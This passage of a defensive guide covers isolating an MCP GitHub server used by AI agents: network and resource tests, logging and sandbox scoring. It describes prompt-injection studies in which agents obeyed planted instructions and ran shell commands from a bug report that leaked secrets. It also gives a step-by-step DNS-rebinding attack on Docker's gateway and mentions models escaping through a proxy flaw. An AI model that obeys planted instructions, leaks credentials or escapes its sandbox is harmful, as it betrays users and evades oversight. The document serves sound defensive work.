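| Host services | Start a web server on the host and request it at 172.17.0.1 | No connection | The page, or an entry in the web server's log |
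| Request rules | `curl -i http://issues-egress:8080/gists` | Error 403 from the proxy | Any response from GitHub, even an error |
| Token replacement | Request the issue list through the proxy with a made-up login header | The list of issues | Error 401 from GitHub, because the proxy passed the made-up header on |
| Masking, plain token | Have the agent post a fake token to an issue in a test repository | The gateway refuses the call | The comment appears |
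| Masking, encoded token | Repeat with the fake token in base64 | A refusal only if the scanner decodes base64 | The comment appears although the scanner should decode base64 |
| Memory limit | `python3 -c 'b"x" * (400 * 2**20)'` | "Killed", and `oom_kill` rises | The command ends without an error |
| Process limit | `for i in $(seq 200); do sleep 30 & done` | "Resource temporarily unavailable" after about 60 | All 200 processes start |
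| Signature | On the host, run the verification script on an unsigned image, then on one signed by an unrelated account | Cosign stops the script both times | The script reaches `docker pull` |
| Moved tag | In a test registry, start an image by digest, move its tag to another image and start the digest again | The original image runs | The other image runs |

If `curl` is missing or the operator mistypes an address, the request fails and the network block seems to work. The operator should therefore first run each network command in an ordinary container to confirm that it succeeds there.

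The memory and process tests have fixed sizes so that a missing limit doesn't crash the host. The token must be fake because a failed test publishes it, but it must also match the format of a real one. GitHub's fine-grained tokens have 22 letters and digits after `github_pat_`, then an underscore and 59 more. A strict scanner won't match a shorter fake, so the test would appear to fail even if the scanner works.

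### When to repeat the tests

The operator should repeat the network tests whenever Docker or the host restarts, because the ICMP flaw in Docker Sandboxes appeared only after a restart. The operator should repeat every test in the table after upgrading Docker, the kernel, the gateway or the proxy, because defaults can change between versions.

Changing a tool's configuration or image means rerunning its tests, including the resource tests if the new version needs different limits. Changes elsewhere on the machine can matter too. ToolHive collects the host's addresses when it deploys a server, so Stacklok tells users who later create another Docker network to remove and rerun the server so that its proxy has the new addresses.

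According to Docker's command reference, Docker's gateway watches its configuration files and reconfigures itself when they change, which makes changes harder to notice. With `--watch=false`, changes take effect only after a restart, so the operator knows when to test. The `--dry-run` option starts the gateway without accepting connections, so it catches configuration errors but cannot show whether a block works.

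A script can run most of the tests in the table. Testcontainers, a testing library from Docker, can start a temporary copy of the gateway with a single tool, such as `add_issue_comment`, and a test token.

### Test the agent with real tools

The tests so far don't involve the model, except for the two masking tests. Testing whether an agent resists a planted instruction is harder, because the same model may follow it in one run and not in the next.

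*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox called GrantBox, built for such tests. It runs real MCP servers in a container, checks that they are working and restarts them when they fail. An interceptor records each request the servers send to outside services, including login steps and parameters. The researchers installed 10 servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, email, Notion pages, files and Git repositories, among other things.

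A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason. More than a third of the attacks were meant to steal data, and others to disrupt cloud systems, destroy data, tamper with the user's work or exhaust resources. For each ordinary request, the researchers picked five attacks at random and inserted them into the agent's work. This gave 500 cases for each of four models in each of two modes, or 4,000 in total.

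| Model | Success rate of attacks when the agent chose each step as it went | When it wrote a full plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning helped three of the four models, probably because the agent could compare an injected request with its plan, but DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with planning. The paper also suggests that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish that, and the pattern disappears when the agents plan first.

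The overall rate of 84.8% was measured on models without any defences, against attacks written to be convincing. Newer models may do better, but the result still supports building the GitHub server's controls on the assumption that the agent will obey a planted instruction.

A few clean runs are weak evidence that an attack will fail. If an attack works 85% of the time, three attempts will almost certainly expose it. If it works 5% of the time, three attempts will miss it about 86% of the time, and the operator needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A network block behaves the same way every time, so one test after each change is enough.

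Tests with real services need separate accounts. GrantBox can rebuild its container after an attack, but that doesn't restore a file the agent deleted in someone's cloud account. For the GitHub server, the operator can create a test repository, plant an instruction in one of its issues and compare the agent's tool calls with the proxy's log.

### The gateway as a target

An attacker who takes over the GitHub server gets one restricted container, but one who takes over the gateway may get all the tools, their credentials and control of the host, because many gateways start containers through the Docker socket. Collabnix describes a sample set-up that gives Docker's gateway the socket and also makes it available over the network. Some users may not know they have a gateway, since Docker Desktop starts one in the background when the MCP Toolkit is on.

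Docker's gateway had a flaw that let a web page use the tools behind it (CVE-2025-64443). The attack, called DNS rebinding, exploits the browser's rule that a script may read data only from the site it came from, which the browser identifies by scheme, host name and port:

1. The user opens a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement. The script comes from `attacker.example` on the port that the gateway uses.
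2. The attacker changes the DNS record for `attacker.example` to 127.0.0.1, the address by which every computer refers to itself.
3. The script sends another request to `attacker.example`. The browser looks the name up again and connects to the gateway on the user's machine. Because the name and port are unchanged, it lets the script read the response.
4. The script asks for the list of tools and calls them.

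In the running example, the script could post comments in issue 17. The container's network rules wouldn't stop it, because the calls would arrive through the gateway and the proxy would add the real token as usual. According to *CVE-2025-64443 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, the flaw affected versions up to 0.27.0 when the gateway ran in `sse` or `streaming` mode. GitHub rated its severity 7.3 out of 10. Version 0.28.0 fixes it, and the default `stdio` mode was not vulnerable because it opens no network port.

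The image-label flaw described earlier was worse, since it gave a malicious image root access to the host. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists May 20, 2026 as the date the flaw was reported to Docker, and Docker had published an advisory by June 18. Gateway updates are therefore as urgent as kernel updates.

An operator can reduce the gateway's power in several ways:

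- **Use `stdio` mode.** If several programs must share a gateway over the network, it should listen only on 127.0.0.1 and require the secret in `MCP_GATEWAY_AUTH_TOKEN`, which a web page cannot know. ToolHive always opens a local web port, but by default it accepts browser requests only from an automatic list of local origins.
- **Limit what it offers.** The `--servers` and `--tools` options restrict the gateway to named servers and tools. The `--enable-all-servers` option does the opposite.
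- **Keep credentials elsewhere.** In the running example, the proxy holds the GitHub key, so a stolen gateway yields no token that works from another computer.
- **Take away the Docker socket.** In static mode, the gateway connects to servers that are already running, so it should not need the socket. Docker's examples on pkg.go.dev, a directory of Go software, mark the Compose version of this mode as experimental.
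- **Give it a less powerful Docker Engine.** In rootless mode, Docker Engine runs as an ordinary user, so control of its socket gives an attacker that user's rights instead of root's. Docker also has an example that runs the gateway and its servers inside a second Docker Engine in a container. Such a container usually needs broad privileges on the host, so a microVM is a safer place for it.

### What to log

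Docker's *MCP Security* recommends logging requests and responses at the gateway for audits and investigations. Full responses would fill the log with issue text and perhaps secrets, so for the GitHub server the gateway can record the time, session, tool, arguments, result size and any refusal. The proxy records each request's method, path, destination address and status, and whether it added the token. The host records the digest of each image it started and when the kernel killed a process.

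The operator can learn most by comparing the gateway's log with the proxy's. Each request to GitHub should follow a tool call. If the proxy logs a new comment at 3:12 a.m. and the gateway has no call to the comment tool at that time, the server acted by itself. The server's own log is not reliable evidence of this, because hostile code controls what is written there.

A log can also mislead when every entry is accurate. Docker's log for CVE-2026-136998 showed an allowed connection but not the key that the proxy had added. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that an attacker who exploited those flaws could look like the legitimate application in Amazon's logs, since both would use the same credentials. In the running example, GitHub's records likewise show the app's name on every comment, whoever caused it.

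An agent can leak secrets through its normal output. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked agents that AI companies run on their own code repositories. Meged put shell commands in a bug report. The agent ran them because they looked safe, then posted the results in the discussion thread, as it normally does. Anthropic fixed each variant that Meged reported, but in the last round Meged still recovered secrets without any trace in the logs or any connection to an attacker's server, so an alarm for unknown destinations would not have detected the leak.

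A missing log entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. ToolHive's audit log is off unless the operator adds `--enable-audit`. Its separate tracing feature, which follows calls through the system, records only 10% of them by default, so it has a 90% chance of missing any single malicious call. A ToolHive server's log may also show harmless DNS errors when the server contacts a service on the host. The connection still works because the proxy looks up the name itself.

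### Score the result

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy gives operators a way to compare such configurations. In georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, its creator presents it as an answer to the vague use of the word "sandboxed". It divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each:

- **0:** nothing enforces the restriction.
- **1:** the program inside can ignore it.
- **2:** separate software enforces it, and only someone outside can change it.
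- **3:** the kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- **4:** the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox, or hardware separates it.

The full scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives a typical score for each common mechanism. The GitHub server scores as follows:

| Layer | Mechanism in the example | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | Ordinary container with Docker's system-call filter | 2 |
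| Resource limits | Cgroups | 3 |
| File system | Read-only image and no host folders | 2 |
| Network | Internal network with one proxy | 2 |
| Credentials | Proxy outside the container adds the token | 4 |
| Control of actions | Gateway and proxy rules | 2 |
| Logging | Log of every tool call and request | 2 |

The same server running directly on a laptop would score 0 for all seven. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measures how fine-grained each control is. The example's network control scores 3 because the proxy checks the method and path, while a proxy that checks only host names would score 2.

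Fixed thresholds turn these scores into a rating for each of seven threats. Data theft, for example, counts as addressed if the file system, network and credential layers each score at least 2. The GitHub server meets the thresholds for all but privilege escalation, which includes breaking out of the container and requires a 3 for compute isolation.

That rating depends on a judgment call. One part of the guide gives a container with a system-call filter a 3, while another reserves 3 for stronger boundaries such as gVisor when the evidence is unclear. With a 3, the server would pass all seven thresholds. The lower score seems right, because Copy Fail worked from containers with Docker's default filter. The lower score also reduces the file system score, since under the guide a layer that depends on the container boundary can't score higher than the boundary itself.

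The credential score of 4 is probably too high. The guide assumes that a proxy outside the sandbox stays secure if an attacker escapes, but the example's proxy runs on the same host, where an attacker with root access could read its key. Moving the proxy to another machine would justify the score.

Scores can show an operator which layer has no protection and which relies on a convention that a program can ignore. They rate the type of control, not whether it has a bug. TechRadar estimated a network score of 2 for the environment from which OpenAI's models reached the internet in July 2026. That environment had a single approved proxy, as the GitHub server does, and the models got out through an unknown flaw in the proxy. The public reports contained too little detail to score most of the other layers.

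The thresholds also miss harms that earlier sections described. Data theft counts as addressed in the example, although the agent could still post private text in a permitted comment. Tampered dependencies count as addressed because the file system, network and logging scores are high enough. No layer covers signatures, so removing the digest and the verification script would not change any score.

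The guide recommends combining products and taking the highest score in each layer. This works only if both products protect the same program. If a user runs a coding agent in Docker Sandboxes and registers the GitHub server as a local command, the combined score for compute isolation is 4, but the server runs on the host, outside the microVM.

Most published scores come from documentation, so the project offers a program, `ast-probe`, that tests a sandbox from inside. It would score the GitHub server inaccurately. It finds no credentials in the container, so it reports that it cannot assess that layer instead of giving a 4. It also cannot read logs outside the container. It may rate the control of actions too highly, because most of the actions it tries would fail for an ordinary account on a read-only file system, even without rules on actions. The operator would have to put the program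 in the test image, because the temporary folder doesn't allow programs to run. ControlPlane's *Announcing the Sandbox Probe* describes a similar tool that reports which resources a program in the sandbox can reach. Both tools are more useful for comparing the same configuration before and after an upgrade than for giving a final grade.

According to TechRadar's article, the taxonomy also has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and its logging score doesn't measure how quickly a person learns of a problem. The operator can prepare for a containment failure by writing down the response steps. For the GitHub server, they would suspend the GitHub App, which immediately cuts off its tokens, then save the logs before stopping the containers, because Docker deletes the server's own log with its container.
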